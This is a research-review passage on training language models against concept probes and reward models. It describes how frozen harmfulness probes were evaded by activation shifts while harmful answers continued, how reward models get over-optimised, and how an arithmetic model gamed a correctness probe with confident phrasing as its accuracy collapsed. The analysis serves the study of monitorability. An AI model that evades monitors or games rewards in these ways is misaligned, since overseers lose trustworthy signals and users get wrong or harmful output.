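Quantisation can change a model's weights more than reinforcement learning does. For normally distributed weights, rounding to 16 evenly spaced values changes a matrix by roughly a tenth of its norm, about 90 times the relative change that *What Broke & Why* measured after 200 steps of reinforcement learning. But rounding errors point in many unrelated directions, so their effects on a readout largely cancel. Even a tiny change can shift the readout a lot if it is aligned with the probe.

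The damage varied by concept, from 57% of combinations for personal information to 8% for unsafe requests and their safe lookalikes. Some of the fine-tuning trained models to remove personal information from text, which fits the idea that training moves the concepts it targets. But other fine-tuning targeted refusal, and the unsafe-request probe stayed fairly stable. This is compatible with Du and colleagues' finding that refusal directions change, because a probe can still detect an unsafe request after training has changed how the model determines whether to refuse it.

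Refitting the probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC in a sample of 42 combinations, so most of the lost information was still decodable. Duan also tried a repair that needs no labels, which was to run the same prompts through the old and new models, fit a map from the new activations to the old ones, and apply the frozen probe to the result. In a separate test, this worked for all 111 combinations that needed repair. But these models had not been trained against the probes, so the result is only weak evidence about whether the repair would work if they had been.

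### Extending results from short runs

Drift might level off, build up steadily or speed up, and there is some evidence for each. The share of changed weights levelled off in Mukherjee and colleagues' run. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that most weights followed nearly straight paths under reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, which suggests steady movement. In Beigi and colleagues' experiment, the model could not yet explain the tricks at step 90 and did not use them regularly until long after that, so a study that stopped at step 90 would have missed both changes.

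A readout reward could also speed up drift once the model runs out of easy improvements. Early in training, the model may earn more reward by making its text better. Later, a larger share of the remaining differences in reward may come from the probe's errors, and training then favours answers that exploit those errors.

The table uses made-up numbers to show why early measurements cannot establish how far the readout will drift with more training. In every row, the readout has moved by 0.10 after 200 steps.

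| Pattern of drift | 200 steps | 400 steps | 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off (exponentially, over about 200 steps) | 0.10 | 0.137 | 0.158 |
| Random signs (grows with the square root of steps) | 0.10 | 0.141 | 0.50 |
| Steady | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2.5 |
| Steady, then ten times faster after step 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 20.5 |

At 400 steps, the first two rows differ by 0.004, less than ordinary measurement noise, and the last two are identical. By 5,000 steps, the first two differ by a factor of three and the last two by a factor of eight.

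To distinguish these patterns, a trainer could save checkpoints at doubling intervals, such as steps 100, 200, 400 and so on, and run each one on the same texts. The trainer would record the average readout at each checkpoint, along with the accuracy of a frozen probe and a refit probe. A second run, identical but without the readout reward, would measure the background drift. Repeating each run with several random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance.

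On a log-log plot of drift against training steps, the slope is near 0 if drift is levelling off, about 0.5 if the pushes have random signs, 1 if drift is steady and more than 1 if it is speeding up. Plotting drift against KL and reward too would show whether a flat stretch means the readout has settled or only that the model has stopped learning. The test also has to last as long as the planned training, because a run that ends at step 400 cannot detect a change that begins at step 1,000.

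## Experiments that train through a concept probe

Most of the drift measured so far came from training that did not use the readout. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, by Libon, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), is the most direct test of what happens when a readout of the live model is the training target.

### A loss computed from a harmfulness probe

The researchers wanted to make models stop helping with harmful requests, so they started with two models that usually helped. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 complies with most such requests without modification. Llama-3-8B-Instruct normally refuses, so they first removed its refusal direction. They used a third model, Qwen3-14B, for a separate experiment on honesty.

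The harmfulness probe was a linear probe at layer 19, fitted on BeaverTails, a public collection of answers that annotators marked as safe or unsafe. Each token got the label of its whole answer, and a positive score meant harmful. At each fine-tuning step, the model answered eight harmful and eight harmless requests, and the probe scored every token of those answers.

The scores went into a hinge loss. If the safety margin is −1, a token that scores 2 adds 3 to the loss and a token that scores −1.5 adds nothing. A KL term, measured on harmless exchanges, discouraged changes to ordinary answers.

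Gradients passed through the probe into a rank-64 low-rank adapter, so training acted directly on the activations. The adapter covered every layer, but only the KL term trained the layers above layer 19. The harmfulness runs lasted 50 steps, which is short even for research.

Libon and colleagues compared a frozen probe with two kinds of refit probe:

- A continuously updated probe was the same probe after further fitting at each step, on the BeaverTails answers as the changed model now represented them.
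- A restarted probe went through the same refitting, but from new random weights each time.

They also tried a detector they call a polytope. It has 16 linear boundaries instead of one, and an activation counts as harmful if it crosses any of them. In the main version, a small learned network transforms the activation first, which makes the detector non-linear.

### Frozen and updated probes as targets

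With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero, but the models kept giving harmful answers. StrongREJECT uses a language model to rate, from 0 to 1, how much an answer helps with a harmful request. On 100 test requests, the scores stayed above 0.40 for both models and both detectors. With updated probes, harmfulness fell much further.

The table gives StrongREJECT scores on a second set of 40 harmful requests. For each run, the researchers picked the checkpoint that was least harmful on the first set, among those that kept at least 95% of the starting model's score on three general benchmarks. The last two columns show how well a new linear probe, fitted after training, separated harmful from harmless answers.

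| Detector | Treatment | Harmfulness, Mistral | Harmfulness, Llama | Refit AUROC, Mistral | Refit AUROC, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Linear probe | Frozen | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Linear probe | Updated | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Linear probe | Restarted | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Polytope | Frozen | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
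| Polytope | Updated | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Polytope | Restarted | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

For comparison, the original Llama model, with its refusal direction intact, scores 0.09. Neither way of refitting was consistently better than the other, so refitting the probe to the changing activations mattered more than the method used.

The frozen probes failed because training shifted the activations of harmful and harmless answers together, against the probe's direction, until the harmful ones crossed the fixed boundary. Suppose harmful tokens score 2 on average and harmless ones −2. Lowering every score by 3 puts the averages at −1 and −5. With a margin of −1, the loss for the average harmful token falls from 3 to 0, although the two groups are as far apart as before.

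As in the toy model, a pure shift leaves the probe's AUROC unchanged but makes its original threshold fail. A very small weight change can produce such a shift, and the KL term does little to prevent it.

Refitting the probe removes the benefit of the shift. In the example, a refit probe would put its boundary at −3, halfway between −1 and −5, so the average harmful token would again score 2. Over a run, the updated and restarted probes rotated up to about 90 degrees from the original direction.

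*Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, a workshop version of the study, reports the same contrast between frozen and refit probes and gives the same explanation for it.

The benefit of probe training over ordinary post-training depended on the amount of data. Libon and colleagues trained Mistral with probe training and with DPO, using the same pairs of answers. Probe training gave a better trade-off between harmfulness and general ability with 500 to 1,000 pairs, but the two methods were similar with 5,000.

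### Honesty under pressure

For honesty, the researchers fitted probes on Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and deceptive answers, and applied them at 16 layers of Qwen3-14B for 30 steps. They then tested the model on 100 items from MASK, a benchmark that first asks a model what it believes and then pressures it to say otherwise. The score is the share of items on which the answer under pressure does not contradict the stated belief.

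Honesty rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with updated linear probes, 0.70 with the non-linear polytope and 0.75 with a linear polytope, while general ability stayed close to the starting model's. In one item, the user demanded an article proving that Tyrannosaurus rex never existed. The starting model invented a declassified memo and a whistleblower, although it had said beforehand that the animal was real. The model trained with the polytope replied that the fossil evidence was overwhelming.

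The gain in honesty varied by type of question. With the linear probe, honesty rose from 0.17 to 0.50 on requests for disinformation but stayed at 0.60 on questions about statistics. With the non-linear polytope, it rose only to 0.33 on disinformation but reached 0.90 on statistics. Each category contains few items, so these differences may be partly due to chance.

The overall scores are also slightly inflated, because the researchers used the same 100 items to pick the most honest of up to 30 checkpoints in each run and to score it. With 100 items, each score has a standard error of about 0.05, so the linear probe's gain of 0.16 is large enough to take seriously but not precisely measured.

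The honesty experiment is still the better evidence that training through a probe can change a behaviour as intended. The probe's training data and the test data came from different collections, and the answers stayed coherent and relevant.

### Which kinds of stability survived

Refit linear probes could still decode both harmfulness and dishonesty after training with updated detectors. Their AUROC was 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 in the starting models, and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, compared with 0.99. With 250 test examples in each class, sampling error alone is about 0.015 for an AUROC near 0.88, so most of the changes are too small to interpret.

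Stability in the stricter sense did not hold. When the original harmfulness probe was the training target, it stopped flagging harmful answers at its original threshold. A developer who kept it as a monitor would have seen the flags stop while most of the harmful answers continued.

When the researchers froze the probe, the readout decoupled from behaviour. It reached the safe side, but harmfulness fell only modestly. When they updated the probes, the readout improved together with behaviour, at least as measured by StrongREJECT and MASK.

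The refit AUROC can be high whether the model has evaded the probe or really improved. On Llama, for example, it was 0.90 after training against either a frozen linear probe or an updated one, but the harmfulness scores were 0.53 and 0.22 respectively.

### What a refit probe can show

The refit test used a fixed set of BeaverTails answers with fixed labels. The researchers ran these answers through the trained model, fitted a new probe on some and tested it on others. This shows that the model still represents harmful answers that it did not write itself differently from harmless ones.

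The training loss, by contrast, came from answers that the model wrote itself, so it can fall while the refit AUROC stays high. For example, a model that writes a recipe instead of bomb-making instructions can have harmless activations on its own answer and still distinguish harmful from harmless answers in BeaverTails.

For a monitor, the model's own answers matter more. Libon and colleagues give one example in which the trained Llama model answered a request about a bomb with a dessert recipe. A refit probe scored the answer as harmless on average but gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". They take this as a sign that the harmful concept is still detectable. The high scores on "bomb" also suggest that the probe responds partly to individual words. That would keep a refit probe's AUROC high on texts full of dangerous vocabulary even if the model had lost a more abstract concept of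 harm.

The researchers also tested refit probes on three other datasets for each concept, including one not used in training or evaluation. AUROC fell by at most 0.06 from the starting model's value. This is good evidence that the result does not depend on the quirks of one dataset.

But on MASK, where honesty had improved, the probe was a weak monitor from the start, and training hardly damaged it. Its AUROC was 0.73 in the starting model, 0.72 after training with linear probes and 0.69 after training with the polytope.

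One possible reason is that the probe learned something other than dishonesty. The honesty probes were built from a part of Liars' Bench called "instructed deception". If the deceptive answers in that part nearly always follow an instruction to deceive, a probe can score 0.99 by detecting the instruction.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how much this kind of ambiguity can matter. In its experiments, the prompt gives a model a secret number, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true number and the number the model should say are always the same, so a probe fitted on those trials could be reading either. With a rival, the two are always opposite, so a perfect score for predicting one is the worst possible score for predicting the other.

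Jayabahu used ordinary reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B to play this game, until it lied on every rival trial in the test. At the last layer, a truth probe fitted on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, so it ranked them almost perfectly backwards. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial reached 1.000 on the same activations, so the number was still decodable, and the first probe's failure does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth. The second probe also had about twice as many examples, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from removing the ambiguity.

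Refitting a probe can produce an apparent change even when the model's weights have not changed. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 different system prompts and fitted a new probe on the ally trials for each. These probes' AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while a frozen probe, fitted with another prompt, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all of them. In the most extreme case, the refitted and frozen probes both classified new ally trials perfectly but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials.

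Refitting a probe can change what it detects, as well as helping it tolerate changes in the model better than a frozen probe. Before comparing AUROCs across checkpoints, an auditor should check that the labels separate the concept from its likely substitutes. For dishonesty, the labeled examples should include honest answers given despite an instruction to lie, and lies told without one.

### An older version of the test

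Researchers were already using fresh classifiers to check adversarially trained networks in 2018. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tried to make a concept undecodable, the opposite of what Libon and colleagues wanted, so that a tweet classifier could not base its decisions on the author's race, gender or age.

Their network had an encoder, which turned each tweet into a vector, and a classifier that used the vector for a task such as predicting sentiment. A second classifier, the adversary, learned to predict the demographic attribute from the same vector. Its gradients reached the encoder with their sign reversed, so the encoder learned to make the adversary fail. The adversary kept learning throughout training, much like a continuously updated probe.

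The adversary's accuracy hovered around 50%, which was chance because the two groups were equally common, so by that measure the method worked. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same tweets. Across four combinations of task and attribute, it recovered the attribute with 56.0% to 63.1% accuracy, compared with 59.4% to 71.5% when the encoder was trained without the adversary. Adversarial training had therefore removed some, but not all, of the information about the attribute.

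They tried larger adversaries, stronger penalties and groups of up to ten adversaries. None of these removed the information completely in every setting, and the strongest versions could stop the network from learning its main task. They concluded that the adversary's score during training "cannot be trusted" and that researchers should verify it with a separate classifier.

Elazar and Goldberg were trying to remove the information from the encoder, so what remained was a failure for them. The same result is encouraging for a developer who wants to keep monitoring a concept after training against it, because the concept was hard to erase even when that was the aim. But a classifier with 56% accuracy would make a poor monitor, even though it proves that some information is left.

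In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019), Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues questioned how much the fresh classifier had really found. They repeated the experiments on gender and age and tested the classifiers on other collections of text. After adversarial training, accuracy for age was 53.5% on new authors from the original collection, 50.3% on hotel reviews and 50.2% on social media posts, but 55.1% on blogs.

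The classifiers did little better on other collections when the encoder had trained without an adversary. For age, accuracy fell from 67.9% on the original collection to between 50.3% and 51.0% on the other three. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the fresh classifiers had mostly learned correlations specific to one sample of tweets. They did not test race, for which Elazar and Goldberg had found 59.7% accuracy on 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training.

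By this standard, the refit results for harmfulness are much stronger than the early results for gender and age. The probes that Libon and colleagues fitted on BeaverTails reached AUROCs of at least 0.91 on the other three collections after training with updated detectors.

### What the models wrote instead

A probe loss penalises answers when the probe detects harmfulness in the model's activations, but it doesn't specify what a good answer would be. At the selected checkpoints with updated probes, at most 1% of answers to harmful requests were explicit refusals, and the models avoided harmful content in other ways.

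Some answers reinterpreted the request, as with the dessert recipe. Others only appeared to comply. For example, a model asked for a program to break into a network might produce a template with a comment where the working code should be. Some answers praised the question and then gave harmless advice.

Disrupted text made up a large share of the answers, especially on Mistral. These answers repeat a phrase endlessly, count upwards without content or break off after a few words. StrongREJECT gives them a good score because they don't help anyone commit a crime. Part of the improvement in the harmfulness columns therefore comes from disrupted text rather than sensible handling of dangerous requests. The abstract of *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* mentions the reinterpreted requests and the flattering changes of subject, but not the disrupted text.

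The damage was mostly limited to harmful requests. On 250 safe requests that sound dangerous, the trained models refused at most 6%, compared with 1% to 2% for the starting models. This is consistent with measuring the KL term only on harmless exchanges.

The new behaviour was also fragile. Libon and colleagues fine-tuned four of the trained Llama models on 400 harmless conversations for only 75 steps, and all four lost the safety they had gained from the targeted training. The harmfulness score of the model trained with the updated polytope rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while the original Llama model stayed at 0.12 after the same fine-tuning. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that further training easily overrides the adapter's small change.

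### Toxicity, with and without gradients through the probe

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, used a probe in two ways on one small model, a version of Gemma-3-1B without alignment training. The model responded to toxic comments from an online forum, and a separate text classifier labeled each response as toxic or non-toxic. Wehner and Fritz fitted linear probes at layer 20 to predict these labels from the average activation over each response.

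In the supervised variant, the model learned to predict the toxic comments, and the loss included the probe's estimate that the model's activations were toxic. Gradients passed through the probe, which was frozen. The aim was to let a model learn from unfiltered data without becoming toxic.

In the preference variant, the probe was used only to select training pairs, and gradients did not pass through it. The starting model wrote five responses to each comment, and the responses that the probe scored as least and most toxic formed a pair. Ordinary DPO then trained the model to prefer the less toxic one. Because the probe scored the responses before training began, shifting the activations during training could not improve those scores. A comparison run used the text classifier to select the pairs.

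After training, Wehner and Fritz checked three kinds of probe: the probes used in training, held-out probes fitted on the starting model, and new probes fitted on the trained model.

| Training | Toxic responses | AUROC, training probes | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, no probe | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
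| Supervised, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The starting model gave toxic responses to 22% or 23% of the comments. DPO reduced this rate substantially, whether a probe or a classifier chose the pairs. Supervised training on toxic comments raised it to 38%, and adding the probe term lowered that only to 35%. This is a difference of three responses out of 100, from one run of each kind.

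The supervised results are consistent with mild evasion. With one probe in the loss, the training probe's AUROC was 0.032 lower than without it, while the retrained probes did slightly better. Wehner and Fritz think training mainly lowered the probe's scores and kept their order, so a lower threshold would restore much of the accuracy. The same kind of shift caused the frozen probes to fail in the harmfulness experiment. But the behaviour hardly changed, so the high AUROCs are weak evidence about what stronger pressure would do.

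More surprisingly, probes in the preference experiments kept their accuracy better when a probe had chosen the training pairs than when a text classifier had. Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning to tell the probe's preferred responses from its rejected ones encourages the model to keep the features that the probe reads.

Another possible explanation is that training on pairs chosen by the text classifier removed the responses it rated clearly toxic and left borderline cases, which are harder for any probe to separate. The same classifier labeled the test responses, which the trained models wrote themselves. Testing all the models' probes on the same responses would show whether the representation had changed or only the text.

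The numbers are also uncertain. After training with the text classifier, only 11 of 100 test responses were toxic. If the AUROC of 0.770 came from a similar sample, its standard error would be nearly 0.09. Wehner and Fritz describe the results as noisy.

Their ten probes were each fitted to a different set of 500 examples, all processed by the same unchanged model. The average cosine similarity between two probes was only 0.25, an angle of about 75 degrees, so probes for the same concept can point in very different directions even without fine-tuning. When a refit probe in the harmfulness experiment turned by up to 90 degrees, some of that rotation may therefore have come from refitting, and the angle alone does not show how far the concept moved.

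## Experiments that use a readout as a reinforcement-learning reward

Reinforcement learning usually treats a probe's score as a plain number, so the updates favour texts that score well. Of two such experiments from 2026, one made a model invent fewer facts, while the other more than halved a model's accuracy at arithmetic even as its reward rose almost to the maximum.

### Rewarding corrections of invented facts

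Prasad and colleagues first collected labels. Their starting model, Gemma-3-12B-IT, wrote four answers to each of about 21,000 questions on subjects such as biography, medicine and law. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, listed the checkable claims in each answer, about 65 on average, and looked them up on the web. The evidence supported 65% of the nearly 5 million claims, did not support 23%, and was insufficient for the rest.

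The researchers then showed the starting model each unsupported claim and told it to maintain, correct or retract the claim. Gemini graded the corrections and retractions. Only 15% of the corrections fixed the error without adding a new one, while 69% of the retractions withdrew the right thing.

They used these labels to fit four probes on the starting model's activations. One finds the claims in an answer, and another estimates whether a claim is false. The other two estimate whether a correction or a retraction has succeeded, each with an AUROC of 0.88. All four probes are nonlinear. The claim finder is a small transformer, and the other three learn which tokens to weight most heavily before they compute a score.

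Each round of training then works as follows:

1. The live model answers a batch of questions.
2. A frozen copy of the starting model processes the answers, and the first two probes use its activations to flag claims that are probably false.
3. The live model makes 32 attempts to deal with each flagged claim, in a separate context.
4. The frozen copy, prompted to act as a judge, checks that each attempt is readable, specific and consistent with the chosen action. An unreadable attempt earns −0.2 and a vague one earns 0.
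5. If an attempt passes, the matching probe reads the frozen copy's activations on it and estimates the chance that it succeeded. This estimate, after some adjustments, is the reward.

One adjustment gives retractions less reward than corrections, because they are easier. Another keeps the mix near 60% corrections and 40% retractions.

Training lasted 360 steps with 32,768 attempts per step, or nearly 12 million in total. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000 for the same steps.

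### Where the reduction came from

On 999 new questions, the full system produced 58% fewer false claims than the starting model alone. The full system keeps the probes running after training and uses best-of-32 sampling. The model makes 32 attempts at each flagged claim, the system selects the most common action, and a probe picks the best attempt with that action.

The table splits the reduction into three sources, in percentage points of the starting model's false claims.

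| Set-up | The model's own answers | Corrections left in context | Direct fixes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model with probes | 0 | 26 | 5 | 31 |
| Trained model, corrections kept out of the answer | 10 | 0 | 21 | 31 |
| Trained model, one attempt per claim | 10 | 35 | 12 | 57 |
| Trained model, best of 32 | 10 | 35 | 13 | 58 |

The first source is the change in what the model writes without help from the probes. The second arises because the system inserts each correction while the model is still writing the answer. The model then makes fewer false claims in the rest of the answer, partly because it doesn't build on the original error. Direct fixes are the number of flagged claims that the model successfully corrects or retracts, minus any errors it adds.

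With the same probes, the starting model reached 31 of the 58 points before any training. Training added about 26 points before best-of-32 sampling, but only 10 of these would remain if a developer switched the probes off.

The model's answers contained 63.4 claims on average, compared with 63.6 before training, so it did not achieve this by saying less. Gemini preferred its answers in 50.9% of 1,000 blind comparisons. Most benchmark scores barely changed, though MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2.

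Gemini supplied both the labels for the probes and the final grades. If it wrongly rejects some kind of true claim, the probes will learn the same mistake, and the resulting errors will be graded as improvements. Prasad and colleagues audited the labels by hand to guard against this.

### Reading the reward probes on the trained model

The researchers compared the two sources of activations using best-of-32 sampling. The shares of claims fixed and retracted were essentially the same whether the reward probes read the starting model or the trained model. In the accompanying blog post, Prasad and colleagues write that this suggests the representations "are more stable than you might fear", though they call it only a first data point.

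The result is weaker evidence for stability under targeted pressure than it looks, mainly because the reward never depended on the activations of the model being trained, so the gradient came only through the texts the model wrote. The test shows that the probes still worked after the model was rewarded for writing certain texts, which supports the first premise, that ordinary post-training leaves concepts in place, more than the second. The blog post also concludes that changing behaviour is far easier than changing representations, but in this set-up only a change in behaviour could earn reward.

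The measure also would not detect drift that shifted a probe's scores equally for all attempts at the same claim, because best-of-32 sampling depends only on how the probe ranks those attempts.

The transfer test might not have revealed even a change in the ranking. In the main evaluation, best-of-32 sampling raised direct fixes only from 11.8 to 12.5 points, a gain smaller than the 1.3-point uncertainty on the first figure. If choosing the best attempt helped as little in the transfer test, a probe that ranked attempts at random would have done almost as well. A control that picked attempts at random would test this. Comparing the two sets of scores attempt by attempt would measure the drift directly.

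The comparison also used a single training run. Prasad and colleagues say the model might learn to evade the probes with further optimization. Their KL penalty would have offered limited protection in a longer run, because they replaced the reference model with the current model every 192 steps.

### Reward models as readouts

Developers have used readouts to train language models for years, in the form of reward models. A reward model is usually a language model with one extra layer, which turns its last activation h into a score, w·h + b. This score is a linear readout. Developers fit the reward model to people's preferences between answers and usually freeze it during reinforcement learning.

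Developers usually train a reward model's whole network to predict preferences, whereas a concept probe reads existing features and leaves the network unchanged. Prasad and colleagues argue that this favours probes, because a large reward model can fit limited data in many ways, some of which generalise badly, while a small probe on existing features can fit the data in fewer ways.

The classic study of training against reward models is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. A large "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement and labelled the training data for smaller proxy models. As the researchers optimised against each proxy, its score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell.

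They described the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For reinforcement learning, the gain is

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

For best-of-n sampling, it is

R(d) = d(α − βd)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Roughly, α measures how useful the proxy is at first, and β measures how quickly its errors take over. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks where log d = α/β − 1. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the peak is at d = 2.72, or a KL of 7.4 nats, with a gain of 1.36. At 55 nats the gain is back to zero, and beyond that the model is worse than before training.

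The best-of-n curve shows that a readout can fail without any training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also notes that over-optimization occurs under both methods. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, an ICML paper on robot control, used a sparse autoencoder to find features in a robot's control network that seemed to be associated with success. Choosing among candidate actions by these features raised the internal reward far above what random choice gave, but the robot did not succeed more often. The network's weights never changed, so drift cannot explain the failure.

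The hallucination probes did better on this kind of test. When Prasad and colleagues sampled attempts from the untrained model, the success rate kept rising as the number of attempts per claim increased to 256. Choosing one of n samples moves the output distribution by at most log n − (n − 1)/n nats, which is about 4.5 for n = 256. The success rate was therefore still rising at a shift of at most about 4.5 nats, and the test does not show where it would peak.

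Later research has found that improving a reward model helps less than its test scores suggest. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining a reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimization, but each round helps less than the one before. The survey also reports that reward models that reason in words before giving a score consistently beat those that score directly when both are tested on validation data, but this advantage shrinks and often reverses once a policy trains against them. A high AUROC on held-out text is similarly weak evidence that a probe will make a good reward.

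These curves compare two scores for the same text, and neither is computed from the policy's activations. They show that a readout can stop tracking what it was meant to measure even when its own network is frozen, but not what happens to the policy's own concepts. A policy that exploits a reward model might still represent the difference between good and bad answers well, as the coding model in Beigi and colleagues' experiment did when it recognised its own hacks.

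*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) examines the policy's activations. In its case study, a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies, and the policy apologised more and more until training collapsed. The policy's activations on identical text also differed markedly between training steps, although the reward came from a separate model. This shows that the activations changed, but not whether any particular concept became harder to read from them.

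The paper's remedy is to feed the policy's activations into the reward model so that the reward model can adapt as the policy changes. This resembles refitting a probe during training, which worked much better in the harmfulness experiments than keeping the probe frozen. But it also makes the reward depend on the activations of the model being trained.

### A correctness probe as the only reward

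*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), another Stanford student project, compared ordinary and targeted training on the same concept in the same model. It used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, and an arithmetic game called Countdown. The model gets three or four numbers and must write an equation that uses each number once to reach a target. A program scores a correct equation 1, a wrong one 0.1, and an answer it cannot parse 0.

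The ordinary run used the program's score as the reward for 100 steps. A linear probe read the activation at the end of the model's reasoning, just before the answer, and predicted whether the answer would be correct. Probes fitted before training had an AUROC of 0.912, and probes refit after training reached 0.982. A probe fitted before training and then frozen still reached 0.953 afterward. By these measures, ordinary reinforcement learning had kept the concept and made it easier to read.

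The probe also helped choose between finished answers. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. When the model answered only the half of the problems where the probe was most confident, it got 98% right.

Yeung and Ramaswamy then used the probe's estimate as the only reward. They kept the other settings and trained for another 100 steps, starting either from the model already trained with ordinary reinforcement learning or from the earlier fine-tuned model. The checking program still scored the answers, but its scores did not affect training.

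| Step | Probe, after ordinary RL | Checker, after ordinary RL | Probe, fine-tuned start | Checker, fine-tuned start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

In the first run, the model seemed fine for about 30 steps. The probe had been fitted on that model's own answers, so it was most reliable early in the run. A study that stopped at step 20 would have reported a rising reward and stable accuracy. In the second run, the probe had not been fitted on the starting model, and reward and accuracy diverged almost immediately.

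On new problems, the first model's accuracy on its first answer fell from 55.0% to 23.6%, and the second model's fell from 29.0% to 7.3%.

### How the model raised the score

The models had learned to write in a style that the probe associated with correct answers. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven markers of that style, including "let me", "step by step", numbered steps and verification phrases such as "this works". After ordinary reinforcement learning, 15% of answers had at least three of these markers, and the number of markers correlated with correctness at 0.32. In the second probe-trained model, every answer had at least three, and the correlation was 0.03.

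In one problem, the model had to make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68. It wrote (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which uses every number once but equals 84. The models from the two runs also scored well on the same probe in different ways. The first wrote many answers in a row, while the second committed to one answer early.

Gradients did not pass through the probe, so the updates rewarded the model for the text it wrote. But the probe read a copy of the model that the researchers updated to the latest checkpoint every round, so the reward came from nearly the same model that was being trained. Some of the rise to 0.99 could have come from changes in how the model represented the same text. Running the original model on the final answers would separate this effect from changes in the text. The template shows that changes in the text account for at least part of the rise, and a reward read from a fixed copy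 might have been open to the same exploit.

Yeung and Ramaswamy also report that training made the probe's direction affect the model's answers. Before probe training, adding the direction to the activations changed accuracy about as much as adding a random direction. Afterwards, at one steering strength, accuracy was 25.3% when the probe's direction was added and 17.0% when a random one was. They take the 8.3-point gap as a sign that optimization gave partial control over the answers to a direction that had previously been only a correlate.

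The evidence for this is weak. Each condition used about 97 prompts, so the gap has a standard error of nearly 6 points if the two samples are independent. At twice the steering strength, the probe's direction did 5 points worse than the random one. Accuracy without steering was 23.7%, so most of the gap came from the random direction lowering accuracy. A second direction correlated with correctness showed no gap, but a test this noisy could easily miss a small effect.

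### Why the two experiments came out differently

In both experiments, a probe provided the only estimate of whether the model was right, yet one model improved and the other collapsed. The set-ups differ in too many ways to isolate the cause.

| | Hallucinations | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 12 billion parameters | 0.5 billion parameters |
| Activations behind the reward | Fixed copy of the starting model | Copy reloaded every round |
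| Other checks on the text | Readable, specific, consistent with the chosen action | None |
| Weight on the KL penalty | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Steps × learning rate | 360 × 0.000001 | 100 × 0.00001 |

The arithmetic run may have applied more pressure despite being shorter. Its number of steps multiplied by its learning rate is 0.001, compared with 0.00036 for the hallucination run (last row). This product is only a rough guide, because the size of an update also depends on the optimizer and the gradients.

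The checks on the text probably mattered too. In the arithmetic game, confident wording could raise the reward without changing the mathematics. An attempted factual correction had to name the error and give a specific replacement before the probe's score counted. The hallucination probes were also trained on hundreds of thousands of graded attempts, including many corrections that sounded plausible but failed. These examples should make a probe less likely to rate a wrong answer as correct because it sounds confident.

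Probe size is a less likely explanation. The arithmetic probe, a logistic regression on one activation, failed completely even though it was simpler than the probes of Prasad and colleagues, who expected simple probes to leave less room for exploitation than large reward models do.

### Keeping a verified answer in the reward

Yeung and Ramaswamy also tried two ways of combining the probe with the checking program. The first multiplied their scores, so a wrong equation could receive at most 0.1, whatever its probe score. After 100 training steps starting from the fine-tuned model, first-answer accuracy was 61.1%, compared with 58.3% for the checker alone.

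In the second method, the model wrote eight answers to each problem, the probe picked four to learn from, and the checker supplied their rewards. Accuracy was 59.8%, and the model wrote about half as many answer blocks per response. Neither method's gain in accuracy was statistically significant when the researchers counted only one response per problem, but neither run collapsed.

They also propose a third design, which they did not compare with ordinary training. In their form of reinforcement learning, the update for one answer uses its reward minus the average reward of the other answers in its group. They would subtract the average probe score of the other answers instead. Subtracting that average leaves the expected gradient unchanged because it does not depend on the answer being updated. The probe could then reduce noise in the updates without changing what the model is trained to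 do.

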